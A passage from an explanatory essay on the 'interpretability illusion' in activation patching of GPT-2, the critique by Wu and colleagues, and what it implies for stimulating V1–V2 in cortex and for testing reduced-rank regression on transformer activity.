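|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The runs differ along (1, 1, 0) only because of neuron 1, but patching along this direction changes neurons 1 and 2 equally. Neuron 2 rises to 2, which adds 4 to the output. The patch works as well as patching neuron 3, although the signal never normally passes through neuron 2. Patching neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone has no effect.

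Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the two-name task. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in that MLP's hidden layer and another in the residual stream after layer 8 to carry the name's position, and tested both on sentences with new names and wording. They measured the percentage by which patching each direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

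| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activity of the layer 8 MLP | −8% (preference rose) | 0% |
| Trained direction in the hidden layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of that direction that the three copying heads' queries can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

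The hidden-layer direction lost most of its effect when its null-space part was removed, while the stream direction lost little when reduced to the part the copying heads read. Patching the whole MLP did not help. Makelov and colleagues also found an even more effective hidden-layer direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the effect does not depend on anything the MLP learned. They expect such directions in any MLP layer between two components that pass a feature through the stream.

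In GPT-2 XL, a similar patch could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The patch is nearly equivalent to a small edit to the layer's output weights. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

### What the critics dispute

Wu and colleagues accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how a network represents information. Inputs make hidden activity vary in many directions, so there is no reason to expect a faithful representation to avoid the null space. They show that neuron 3's own direction fails the test that Makelov and colleagues used to detect the effect. Removing its component in the output's null space leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that pattern raises the output from 1 to only 1.8.

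The same calculation for (1, 1, 0) gives 2.6, so the misleading direction does better on the test than the true one. If the remaining pattern is first rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, both patches give 5, so neither version of the test favors the true direction. The reply predicts in a footnote that rescaling would make neuron 3's direction look worse, but it does not on this network. The network has a single output, so whatever remains after removing the null space always points along (0, 2, 1). A real MLP layer has 768 outputs, which leaves more room for the two directions to give different results.

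Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden space would swap the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream. They object to mixing them because heads and MLP layers seem to do different kinds of work.

Wu and colleagues also think the effect in GPT-2 is too weak to matter, because the patch changed only 4.2 per cent of answers. The model's preference for the correct name can fall by about 50 per cent without changing the answer, for example when the probability of that name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that circuits often combine several components, and that three contributions of this size would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiment on facts because it trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts.

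Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also concluded that the MLP's activity normally carries hardly any information about the name's position in this task. Together with the random-weights result and the failure of the whole-layer patch, this makes it very likely that the trained direction in the hidden layer created a route instead of finding an existing one. The test that removes the null space is weak evidence on its own.

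### What this means for stimulating cortex

Makelov and colleagues studied only language models, so applying their result to cortex is an inference. If an experimenter estimates a V1 pattern, drives it with light and sees V2 respond, the experiment shows that the pattern can affect V2. V2's ordinary fluctuations might still come from other V1 patterns, because the stimulation may have activated neurons that project to V2 but are normally quiet.

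The risk of finding a misleading pattern depends on how the experimenter chooses it. In recordings of the toy network, neuron 2 never varies, so a regression gives it no weight. Neurons 1 and 3 are identical, so ridge regression divides the weight equally between them. Driving the resulting pattern, (1, 0, 1), affects the output only through neuron 3, which is the normal route. The misleading pattern appears when one searches for the pattern with the largest effect, as the training did in GPT-2. Experimenters who adjust their stimulation until V2 or the animal responds most would be searching in the same way. The trained prefixes in *ReasonCACHE* lay mostly outside the dimensions a model normally uses, which suggests that such searches often end in unused directions.

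Even stimulation that matches the strength of natural fluctuations could also spread to neighbouring neurons and activate a quiet one. In the toy network, none of the values in the patched activity (3, 2, 1) is unusually large, but the combination never occurs naturally, because neuron 2 is always silent and neurons 1 and 3 always have equal activity.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common interventions on language models produce activity outside its natural range, and they prove that this is hard to avoid. For example, if natural activity fills a circle, combining one coordinate from one point with the other coordinate from another can give a point 1.41 radii from the centre. They consider such departures harmless when they fall in the null space of everything that follows, and harmful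 when they activate pathways that natural activity doesn't use. Some harmful changes appear only when the network receives a different input.

Suppressing a pattern has the same weakness as driving it. Holding the activity along (1, 1, 0) at zero turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output falls to zero, as if that pattern had carried the whole signal. A safer experiment would record the source area's response, check whether similar states occur without stimulation, and drive the normally quiet neurons separately from those that fluctuate with V2.

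### Testing the regression where the weights are known

Researchers could use a transformer to test the regression method itself. The simplest test would treat an MLP layer's hidden neurons as the source and the layer's output as the target, because the link between them is exactly linear and its weights are known. Fitting reduced-rank regression to 100 of the 3,072 hidden neurons would show how well a sample of that size recovers the output matrix, whose rank can be as high as 768.

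A test closer to the V1–V2 experiment would use two heads:

1. Run the model on many texts that end in the same sentence but begin differently. Record the first head's output Δ and the later head's query q at each position in that sentence.
2. Subtract the average at each position, which leaves fluctuations like those between repeated presentations of a grating.
3. Fit reduced-rank regression from Δ to q, choosing the rank by cross-validation as for V1 and V2.
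4. Compare the result with the later head's query weights, W_Q.

Apart from the normalisation, q = W_Qᵀ(Δ + z), where z is everything else in the stream. Along the directions in which Δ varies, the least-squares weights therefore tend towards

W_Q + Σ_Δ⁺Σ_Δz W_Q,

where Σ_Δ is the covariance of the first head's output, ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, and Σ_Δz holds the covariances between that output and the rest of the stream. The first term is the true link. The second is the error that other components cause when their activity fluctuates with the first head's. In cortex, the input from unrecorded areas plays the part of z and researchers cannot calculate the error, but in a transformer they can record z and calculate it exactly.

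Researchers could then shorten the recording, or hide most entries of the residual stream, and measure how far the estimated rank falls. They could also push the first head's output along directions that the regression classifies as private and check whether the query changes. This would show how many of these statistically private dimensions are exactly private.

No published study seems to have fitted reduced-rank regression to a transformer's activity and checked the result against its weights. The nearest work uses other networks. Gozel and Doiron fitted the regression to spiking networks they had wired themselves, Barbosa and colleagues tried canonical correlation analysis on a model with two known links, and Iyer and colleagues compared PredNet with mouse cortex. Work on links between transformer components has mostly started from the weights.

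A transformer would be an easier test of the method than a cortical recording, because it has no spiking noise and its later layers send nothing back to earlier ones within a pass. A method that misjudges the rank or the private dimensions there is unlikely to get them right between V1 and V2, so a poor result would be more informative than a good one, which would not validate the method for cortex.
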